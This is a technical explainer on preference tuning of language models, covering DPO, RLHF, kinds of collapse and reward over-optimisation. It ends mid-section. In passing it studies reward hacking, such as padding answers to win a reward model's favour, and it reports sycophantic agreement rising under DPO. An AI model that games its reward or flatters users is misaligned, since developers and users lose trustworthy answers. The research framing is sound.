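# Over-optimisation, overconfidence and representational collapse in preference-tuned language models

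## How preference tuning works

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which developers adjust a language model using comparisons between answers. A person, or another model, looks at two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training on many thousands of these choices makes the model more likely to produce answers of the preferred kind. The method helped turn text predictors into usable assistants, but if developers take it too far, the model's answers can become too similar, its confidence can exceed its accuracy, and the vectors it computes internally can shift or become less varied. Occasionally the model repeats one word over and over. The literature uses the word "collapse" for several of these failures, and many of the explanations start from a few formulas.

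### From a hidden state to the probability of an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a hidden state, a long vector of numbers that depends on all the text so far. In the 14-billion-parameter model of *Ministral 3* (2026), a family from the French company Mistral AI, that vector has 5,120 entries and the vocabulary holds about 131,000 tokens. The output layer turns the final hidden state into one score per token, the token's logit. It does so by multiplying the hidden state, entry by entry, with a vector that belongs to the token, and adding up the products. A function called the softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities p:

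p(i) = exp(z(i)) / (sum of exp(z(j)) over all tokens j)

For a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits leaves these probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the first token's probability to 0.87. Engineers use this scaling effect when they sample text. A temperature of 0.7 means dividing every logit by 0.7 before applying the softmax, which sharpens the distribution a little.

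Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is. It equals minus the sum of p ln p over all tokens, and its unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. The toy distribution's entropy falls from 0.83 nats before the doubling to 0.44 after it. Entropy would be 0 for complete certainty, 1.10 for an even split over three tokens, and about 11.8 for an even split over Ministral's vocabulary.

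The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). This product shrinks quickly with length, so that an answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probability of this answer is −44.6 nats. Longer answers tend to have lower log-probabilities because their sums have more negative terms.

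### Imitation, then comparison

Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a model that continues documents. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers by raising the log-probability of each token in them. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used about 2.27 million such examples for the smaller reasoning model in the open Olmo 3 family. Other models wrote many of the answers.

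Preference tuning usually starts from the SFT model. One copy stays frozen as the reference model, π_ref. Training continues on another copy, called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The policy π defines a probability distribution over answers y to a prompt x. The training data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one.

In the classic recipe, the SFT model writes both answers and people choose between them. Developers now often leave out the human judges. For their reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using model size instead of a judgement of each pair. Further SFT on the chosen answers alone lowered a development model's benchmark average from 70.3 to 64.5, while preference tuning on the pairs raised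 it to 72.9. By that point the model had little left to learn from imitating the good answers, but it could still learn from the contrast with worse ones.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from comparisons, one needs some account of how quality produces choices. The usual account is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a hidden score r, the reward, and makes the chance of winning depend on the gap:

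P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 101 and 100 give the same probabilities as rewards of 1 and 0.

Real raters don't fit this model perfectly. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A) and that raters differ from one another, which a single score per answer cannot represent. The model is still used because it is simple and leads to a convenient loss.

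### RLHF and its exact solution

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the Bradley-Terry model in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, typically the SFT model with a new output that produces a single number, by minimising −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the pairs. They then let the policy write answers and train it to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the KL divergence, the average of ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers the policy generates. It is zero when the policy matches the reference model and grows as they diverge. The weight β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*: a reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy could end up producing a single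 high-reward answer.

This problem has an exact solution. Put both terms under one average and divide by −β, and the task becomes to minimise the average of ln(π / π_ref) − r/β. That is the logarithm of π divided by π_ref × exp(r/β). The product π_ref × exp(r/β) does not sum to one over all answers, so divide it by its own sum, Z(x), to make it a proper distribution. The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between π and that distribution, minus ln Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical, the optimum is

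π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

So the best policy is the reference model with every answer reweighted by its reward, and β controls how strongly. If one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, the reweighting multiplies its odds over the other by 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A small β can therefore turn a modest majority among raters into near-certainty in the policy.

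Nobody can use the formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) calls intractable to compute. With Ministral's vocabulary, there are more than 10⁵¹ possible strings of ten tokens. RLHF instead approaches the optimum by trial and error, usually with a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO.

### From RLHF to DPO

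Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced, runs the formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β ln(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

Now insert this into the Bradley-Terry model. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, and both answers belong to the same prompt, so the β ln Z(x) terms cancel and the intractable sum is gone. What remains contains nothing except probabilities that the two models can compute. Write s(y) = β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) for the score the policy implicitly gives an answer. The DPO loss for one pair is

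loss = −ln σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected))

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. Training needs no separate reward model. The engineers' overview *Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the policy also generates no new answers during training.

A drawback of this simplification is that the KL penalty no longer appears as a separate term. Raheja and Pochhi note that the constraint holds only at the exact optimum and does not restrain the policy during training before it reaches that point.

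To illustrate the loss, suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 nats and the rejected one −42, and that β is 0.1, the default used by Rafailov and colleagues.

| State of the policy | Log-prob. of chosen | Log-prob. of rejected | Change from reference | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −40 | −42 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| After some updates | −38 | −47 | +2 and −5 | 0.7 | 0.403 |
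| Same, with both 10 nats lower | −48 | −57 | −8 and −15 | 0.7 | 0.403 |

At the start, the policy and the reference model agree, so both scores are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) treats that value as the no-preference baseline, where each answer is equally likely to win. In the second row, the chosen answer has gained 2 nats and the rejected one has lost 5. Multiplying the difference of 7 by β gives a margin of 0.7, which means a 67% chance that the chosen answer wins.

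Each update pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected one down, with a weight of β × σ(−margin). The weight is 0.5β in the first row and 0.33β in the second, so pairs that the policy already orders correctly count for less. Rafailov and colleagues found that when they used a method without this weight on a summarisation task, the summaries degenerated into the word "when" repeated over many lines.

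### Why lowering both scores costs nothing

The third row is the odd one. Both answers have lost a further 10 nats, so the chosen answer is now about 22,000 times less probable than in the second row and about 3,000 times less probable than before training began. The loss is the same to the last digit. The algebra takes one line: for any constant c,

(s(chosen) − c) − (s(rejected) − c) = s(chosen) − s(rejected)

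Rafailov and colleagues discuss this freedom in the theory behind DPO, where it does no harm. They prove that adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. A policy also cannot lower its scores for all answers by the same amount, because its probabilities must sum to one. But a preference pair contains only two of the many possible answers, so the policy can lower its scores for both by the same amount and move the probability to answers that nobody compared, without changing the loss for that pair.

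A falling loss also does not guarantee that the chosen answer has become more likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that driving the rejected answer's probability towards zero is enough to improve the objective, whatever happens to the chosen one. Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen answer's probability during such training.

### SimPO and the meaning of β

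Of the many variants of DPO, SimPO departs furthest from the reference model: it drops it. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, score an answer by its average log-probability per token, times β, and ask the chosen answer to win by at least a target margin γ:

loss = −ln σ(β × average(chosen) − β × average(rejected) − γ)

The SimPO paper criticises DPO because its score measures change relative to the reference model, while generation depends on the policy's own probabilities. After DPO training, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. The pair in the table shows how the two measures can differ. If the chosen answer has 50 tokens and the rejected one 60, the averages in the second row are −0.76 and −0.78. With β at 2, the margin is about 0.05, far below a typical γ of 1.

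Averaging log-probabilities over tokens stops long answers from being penalised for their length. However, the average for both the preferred and the rejected answer can still fall. If they fall by the same amount, the SimPO loss does not change, and the formula has no reference model against which to measure the fall. Meng and colleagues report that their policies nevertheless stayed close to the starting model, which they attribute to small learning rates, varied data and the robustness of the models.

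Length also makes values of β hard to compare across papers. Standard DPO adds up log-probabilities over the whole answer, often with a β of 0.1. The Olmo developers divide each answer's log-ratio by its length and set β to 5. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses both conventions in one set of experiments. A length-normalised β of 5 can keep the model less close to the reference model than a standard β of 0.1, because it is equivalent to a standard β of 0.05 for an answer of 100 tokens and 0.001 for a reasoning trace of 5,000 tokens.

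### Where preference tuning sits today

Recent model reports differ in where they place preference tuning. Olmo 3 is trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In a single-run comparison on the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues measured a benchmark average of 70.1 after SFT alone, 72.7 after SFT and DPO, 71.9 after SFT and RLVR, and 74.1 after all three.

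Mistral tunes its Ministral reasoning models on preferences last, after SFT and reinforcement learning. It uses online DPO, in which the current policy writes both answers and a reward model ranks them. Any answer that gets stuck in an endless loop automatically loses. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) likewise describes RLHF as the last stage to change the main weights, after two stages of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and software engineering. The larger *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) moves from SFT to one broad RLVR stage and then to distillation, where the model learns to match more than ten specialised teachers. Preferences also enter through its SFT chat data, for which a reward model picks the best of several candidate answers.

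RLVR differs from preference tuning in that the reward comes from a program that checks each answer. In Olmo 3, the program compares a mathematical result with the known solution and returns 1 or 0, or runs code against test cases. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If four out of sixteen answers pass, each of the four gets a signal of +0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. Training therefore pushes up the probability of the correct answers directly, whereas DPO only requires the preferred answer to become more likely relative to the rejected one. Ettinger and colleagues left the KL penalty out of this stage and saw no over-optimisation or instability as a result.

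Despite its name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can overlap with preference tuning. Olmo 3's RLVR stage also includes open-ended chat, which a language model grades between 0 and 1. A later RLVR stage also does not necessarily remove the effects of preference tuning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with the user more than doubled during DPO, and that the increase persisted through RLVR.

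## What is meant by collapse

Papers on preference tuning use "collapse" for changes in a model's answers, its hidden states or the quality of its text, with no shared definition. Research on model collapse, the decline of models that learn from the output of earlier models, also lacks one. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 publications, including any rise in error on real data, error that grows without limit, and variance that shrinks to zero. At the end of that year, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) still reported that there was no general definition.

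Whether a model counts as collapsed can depend on the definition used. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an experiment in which an image generator's error doubled within five generations and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but a second group looked at the same figure and disagreed because the error had stopped rising.

"Collapse" has four senses that matter for preference tuning. In distributional collapse, the answers to a prompt become too alike. In representational collapse, hidden states lose variation, or one direction comes to dominate them. In preference collapse, the policy favours the majority preference more strongly than the raters did as a group. In degeneration, the text visibly breaks down.

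### Distributional collapse

Distributional collapse is a loss of spread in the distribution of answers to a prompt, measured against a baseline, usually the same model before tuning, on the same prompts. Low entropy alone is not evidence of collapse, because any competent model puts nearly all its probability on one answer when asked for the capital of France.

This sense has several names. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, call it "mode collapse" when RLHF or DPO concentrates a model on the majority's answer. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, call it "output diversity collapse" and compare sixteen sampled answers per prompt. In reinforcement learning it is usually called "entropy collapse". *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*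 (2026) links entropy collapse to the concern that a policy that settles early on a mediocre solution is unlikely to find a better one.

A policy can collapse even when each of its answers is good. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the reward rises and each output scores well while the policy narrows to a small region of possible answers. Reading one answer per prompt will therefore not reveal the collapse.

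### Representational collapse

To measure variation in hidden states, researchers run the model over a fixed set of texts, collect the vectors, subtract their average and compute the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. The eigenvalues of this matrix give the amount of variation along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their total gives shares p, and the effective rank is

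effective rank = exp(−sum of p ln p over all directions)

If four directions have equal shares of the variation, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, although all four are still in use.

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, define representational collapse by usefulness rather than geometry, as the degradation during fine-tuning of the general-purpose representations a model acquired in pretraining. They tuned a model on one task, froze it, and trained a single linear layer on top for each of six other tasks. If that layer did badly, the tuning had damaged something the other tasks needed. They rejected measuring how far the representations had moved, because adding the same constant to all of them changes the distance but not what they can express.

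Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, return to geometry and define collapse as a measurable increase in concentration on a fixed set of texts. They distinguish five kinds:

- The hidden states have a lower effective rank.
- The hidden states point in more similar directions, after allowing for a shift in their mean.
- Prompts from different domains, or different parts of a text, become harder to tell apart.
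- The next-token predictions have lower entropy, larger gaps between the top tokens or worse calibration.
- Successive training stages change the weights along the same directions.

The fourth item describes the model's output, not its hidden states. Including it makes sense in a set of diagnostics, but not when testing whether narrow hidden states lead to overconfident predictions, because counting those predictions as representational collapse makes the answer yes by definition.

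The labels can also mislead, because two papers use "distributional" and "representational" in almost opposite ways. Liu and colleagues call the third item "distributional collapse", although it concerns hidden states. Karouzos and colleagues use "representational diversity" for the range of viewpoints in a model's answers.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, coined the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a policy all but ignores what a minority prefers. They call a milder form algorithmic bias, as when people prefer apples to oranges by 70% to 30% but a model prefers them by 90% to 10%. The two differ in degree, so "preference collapse" can reasonably cover any policy that favours an answer at a higher rate than raters do.

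Collapse is judged against the raters' preferences, not the reference model's. Suppose the reference model splits its probability 95 to 5 between two answers, raters split 70 to 30, and the tuned policy splits 90 to 10. Tuning has made the answers more varied, but the policy still overstates the majority's share.

Whether favouring the majority answer is bad depends on why raters disagree. If 80% of raters mark a sum as correct and 20% misread it, the model should not give a wrong sum a fifth of the time. Slocum and colleagues make this point about their own training data, where raters disagreed in 37% of cases and much of the disagreement was probably noise. Favouring the majority then corrects for raters' mistakes. They also give the example of a survey on how to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the rest divide among three other policies. Here the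 disagreement reflects different opinions, so a model that chooses a higher minimum wage 99% of the time under-represents the views of the other 45%.

### Degeneration

*MixCE* (2023) repeats a common definition of degenerate text as bland, incoherent or stuck in repetitive loops. Bland text is at worst dull, so the narrower sense of visibly broken text covers only incoherence and loops. The paper says incoherence tends to appear when a model samples from its whole distribution, and loops when it always chooses the most probable continuation. Broken text can therefore come from too much spread in sampling as well as too little.

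*ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways that text from preference-tuned models breaks down. In "generation collapse", one token or a few forms of one word dominate the text. In "diffuse degradation", probability spreads thinly across the vocabulary and the model writes strings of unrelated words. Li and colleagues do not count this second form as collapse, and standard counts of repeated phrases do not detect it. They also count a run as collapsed before any broken text has been seen if a single token has absorbed most of the probability that other tokens lost. Their collapse rate is therefore not simply a rate of broken samples.

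### Older uses of the word

*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) describes "neural collapse", in which the last-layer vectors of all training images in a class converge on the class average, while accuracy on new images and robustness improve. One condition for neural collapse listed in *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) is that near-identical vectors belong to the same class. Language fits this condition poorly because the same opening words can continue in many ways.

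*Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2019) describes how most of the learned token vectors crowd into a narrow cone. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes model collapse as a decline over generations of models, each trained on the output of the one before, in which rare cases disappear first.

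### Doubling the hidden states

A model's predictions can become sharper without any narrowing of its hidden states, so collapse in one sense does not imply collapse in the other. Doubling the toy vocabulary's logits of 2, 1 and 0 cut its entropy from 0.83 to 0.44 nats. Training could have the same effect by doubling every hidden state that the output layer reads, since the logits scale with the hidden state. All the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix would then grow fourfold, but their shares, and therefore the effective rank, would stay the same.

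Representations can also collapse when entropy is high. Suppose the model computes the same hidden state in every context, and this state gives all three tokens the same logit. The hidden states don't vary, so representational collapse is complete, but the entropy is at its maximum and the model picks tokens at random.

Representational collapse is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for distributional collapse. The two may still be causally linked in real models, but a researcher who proposes such a link has to show it by experiment. Liu and colleagues note that a training stage may leave the rank of the hidden states unchanged while sharply raising the model's confidence, so they report the individual measures before any combined index.

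### Shifting the hidden states

Suppose that one token's logit is 6 below the highest logit in every context. The token with the highest logit varies with the context and usually suits the sentence. Training then adds the same vector b to every hidden state, which raises the lower token's logit by 8 relative to the previous highest. Its logit is now the highest by 2 in every context. If all other tokens have negligible probability, its probability rises from 0.0025 to 0.88. A model that always picks the most probable token will then write only this one, whatever the prompt.

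The covariance matrix gives no sign of it. Computing the covariance starts by subtracting the mean μ, and a shift that all the hidden states share drops out:

(h + b) − (μ + b) = h − μ

Adding the same vector to every hidden state does not change their effective rank, but it does change the cosine similarity between the raw vectors. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding (10, 10) to both raises it to 0.995, although the difference between them stays the same. Such a shift counts as representational collapse if the term means that one direction dominates the hidden states, but not if it means that they have lost variation. Liu and colleagues therefore report similarity both before and after subtracting the mean.

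Entropy can also be misleading. In the two-token example, entropy at each position rises from 0.02 to 0.37 nats, because the model was more confident in the right token before than it is in the wrong token now. The damage is visible only when one compares contexts and finds that the same token is the most probable in all of them.

Schaeffer and colleagues show a similar confusion in the theory of model collapse. If one repeatedly fits a bell curve to data and draws new data from the curve, the variance shrinks towards zero while the mean wanders. The wandering mean makes the error grow without limit, but this growth is easily mistaken for an effect of the shrinking variance.

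### Sixteen ways to say the same thing

Whether a model's output distribution has collapsed depends on what counts as a different answer. Suppose a model answers a prompt sixteen times, with different wording each time but the same meaning. If the sixteen wordings are equally likely, the entropy over wordings is ln 16, or about 2.77 nats. Grouping the answers by meaning leaves only one group, so the entropy over meanings is 0.

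Responses can also have similar wording but different content. "The drug is safe for children" and "the drug is not safe for children" differ by one word and contradict each other. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measure wording, meaning and logical contradiction separately. They found the first pattern, varied wording with converging content, in the Olmo 3 models.

### Certain and right

Suppose a model gives its preferred answers to a set of arithmetic problems a probability of 0.60 before tuning and 0.95 afterwards. If each problem has two possible answers, the entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.20 nats. The increased confidence is justified if the preferred answers are right 60% of the time before tuning and 95% of the time afterwards. If accuracy rose only to 70%, the entropy would fall by the same amount, but the model would be overconfident by 25 percentage points.

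Entropy cannot distinguish these outcomes because it depends only on the model's probabilities. Distinguishing them also requires knowing how often the answers are right, which calibration measures such as ECE compare with those probabilities. A loss of variety calls for the same caution, because part of it may be mistakes that the model no longer makes. Karouzos and colleagues separate this part from the loss of variety among correct answers.

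### Sharpening and lost information

Some of these changes are easy to undo. Sampling at a temperature of 2 exactly reverses the doubling of the logits. Subtracting b from every hidden state removes the shared shift, and Li and colleagues stopped a real case of generation collapse by subtracting half of the shift's effect on the logits. In such cases the tuned model still contains the information needed to recover the earlier distribution. That information is lost when contexts that used to produce different hidden states now produce the same one, because no later operation on that state can recover the difference.

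Even extreme sharpening can be reversible. In the inequality survey of Slocum and colleagues, the four answers have shares of 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%. Raising these to the tenth power and rescaling them to sum to one gives the first answer a share of 99.996%. Taking the tenth root and rescaling again restores the original shares. This reversal requires access to the probabilities. With sampling alone, it would take about 25,000 samples to expect to see the second answer once.

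Ordinary temperature is unsuitable for longer answers because it acts on one token at a time, whereas the sharpening may have acted on whole answers. For example, a model might choose A or B as its first token. After A, it chooses evenly between two second tokens, which gives the answers A1 and A2, while B has only one continuation.

| Distribution over answers | A1 | A2 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sharpening | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
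| After squaring whole-answer probabilities and rescaling | 0.265 | 0.265 | 0.471 |
| Sharpened model at temperature 2, token by token | 0.257 | 0.257 | 0.485 |
| Sharpened model, square root of whole-answer probabilities, rescaled | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.400 |

Applying the temperature token by token moves the distribution further from the original instead of restoring it. It can even change which answer is most likely. Sampling from the original model at a temperature of 0.5 gives A1 and A2 a probability of 0.346 each and B 0.308. Slocum and colleagues note that an adjustment to whole sequences preserves their ranking, unlike token-level temperature. Higher temperatures also make unsuitable tokens more likely at every position, so a long answer is more likely to contain some. When Slocum and colleagues sampled stories from a DPO model at a temperature of 1.4, some lapsed into fragments of code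 and non-words. Bad text at high temperature therefore doesn't prove that the tuned model has lost its other answers.

Effective rank can also fall without any loss of information. If hidden states vary equally along two directions and the variation along one of them shrinks to a tenth, the effective rank drops from 2 to about 1.06. Multiplying by 10 along that direction restores the original states, and a linear layer like those Aghajanyan and colleagues trained can learn to do this. The information is lost only if the variation falls to zero or becomes too small to separate from noise and rounding error.

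Training on generated data can permanently destroy information. Suppose a model learns only from 1,000 samples of its predecessor's output, and the predecessor produces a certain answer with probability 0.001. The chance that the answer never appears in the samples is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If it doesn't appear, a model that reproduces the sample frequencies exactly will give it a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it without outside data. Shumailov and colleagues call the resulting defects irreversible. Preference tuning rarely erases information this completely because, as *MixCE* notes, a softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero.

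A model can lose information without getting worse at its task. In full neural collapse, the last layer of an image classifier discards everything that distinguishes one cat from another, yet the classifier recognises cats better than it did before the collapse. A language model has to continue far more kinds of text than a classifier has classes, so it is harder to know in advance which distinctions it can lose without harm.

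## Over-optimisation: when the training score rises and quality falls

A policy over-optimises when further training raises its training score but lowers the true quality of its answers. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In RLHF the score comes from a reward model, which only approximates what people prefer.

An overfitted reward model does badly on new comparisons of the same kind as its training data, which a held-out test set reveals. Over-optimisation can happen even when the reward model passes that test, because training the policy changes which answers it writes. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, sorted a policy's answers by whether every token had support in the reward model's training data. The reward model ranked 75.9%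 of pairs correctly for supported answers but only 58.1% for unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported answers grew during training.

Dai and colleagues use "reward hacking" as a synonym for over-optimisation, while *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats over-optimisation of a reward model as a special case of reward hacking. It helps to use "reward hacking" for a behaviour, such as padding answers because the reward model scores longer ones higher, and "over-optimisation" for the divergence between score and quality, whatever behaviour causes it.

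### A stand-in for human judgement

Tracking the rise and fall of quality requires measuring it many times during optimisation, which is expensive with human raters. Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

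They used best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They also used reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Gold scores for a single prompt are erratic, and the best of 30,000 answers to this one, about a pothole, had a gold score of 0.55. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score followed a smooth curve.

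With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the fitted curves for the gain R in gold score are

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the weight of the KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/(2β), and the gain there is α²/(4β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, and the gain is 1. The KL divergence for best-of-n sampling is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so one can also calculate how many samples it takes to reach the peak.

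| Samples n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds near the start of training. They found both formulas by trial and error, but they tested the best-of-n formula more strictly. They chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

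Random error in the proxy cannot explain the downturn by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 above average on the proxy is then, on average, 1 above average in gold score. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but selecting answers with higher proxy scores still raises the average gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep favouring longer answers well after extra length stops improving them.

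Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score declined more slowly. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons did no better than one. The gold score rose less for a policy of 6 billion parameters than for one of 1.2 billion, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain, so KL is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation across methods.

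In these experiments, the KL penalty used in standard RLHF did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. It only made the policy stop moving away from its starting point sooner, much like ending training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. Their design also leaves out any error from the gap between the answers raters choose and what people actually want.

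Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given number of comparisons, M, supports. In their simplified mathematical model, the best achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL budget or ln M, whichever is smaller. Each extra nat of useful KL therefore takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The tests used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, but no trained policies. For their smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, against 57.1% for M itself. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, so the experiment shows sharply diminishing returns but does little to establish the exact formula.

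### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but quality still rises and then falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They compared DPO with two related methods, IPO, which aims for a fixed margin, and SLiC, which stops increasing the margin once it is large enough. They ran each method with seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the policies' summaries of 256 held-out posts against the summaries in the dataset.

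For all three methods, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference model and deteriorated almost at once. IPO's win rate fell least, with little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters. Runs with a loose KL constraint often reached their best win rate a quarter of the way through the first epoch (one pass over the data), after about 23,000 pairs. No pair had been repeated by then, so memorising repeated examples cannot explain the decline.

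The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the general shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as their formula, so the data support a rise and then a fall in win rate but not one particular formula. Rafailov and colleagues also saw this pattern with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on dialogue data. Correcting for answer length did not remove it.

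Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the share of pairs that the policy ordered correctly was clearly related to the win rate. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the best loss may therefore pick one whose summaries have already got worse.

### Answers nobody compared

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two answers in a pair, so a policy can move probability from both to answers nobody compared. Rafailov and colleagues extend this point to whole datasets, where many policies can reach the same minimum loss because there are far more possible answers than pairs.

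*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with three possible answers, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the data contain a single comparison, in which a is preferred to b. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of b's probability to a's, so it is lowest when b has no probability, however little a has. A policy that gives a and c a probability of 0.5 each minimises the loss, but its average true reward is 0.5, compared with 0.675 for the reference model.

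Rafailov and colleagues checked that this also happens in training. They trained a small recurrent network to choose paths through a tree, first by imitating three paths and then on a single preference between two of them. With β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, all three methods moved substantial probability to paths outside the data. Repeated DPO runs spread that probability differently, as expected if the loss does not determine a single solution.

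Whether this does harm depends on how well the data cover the answers that the policy comes to favour. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure coverage with the coefficient

C = average of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over the answers that π writes

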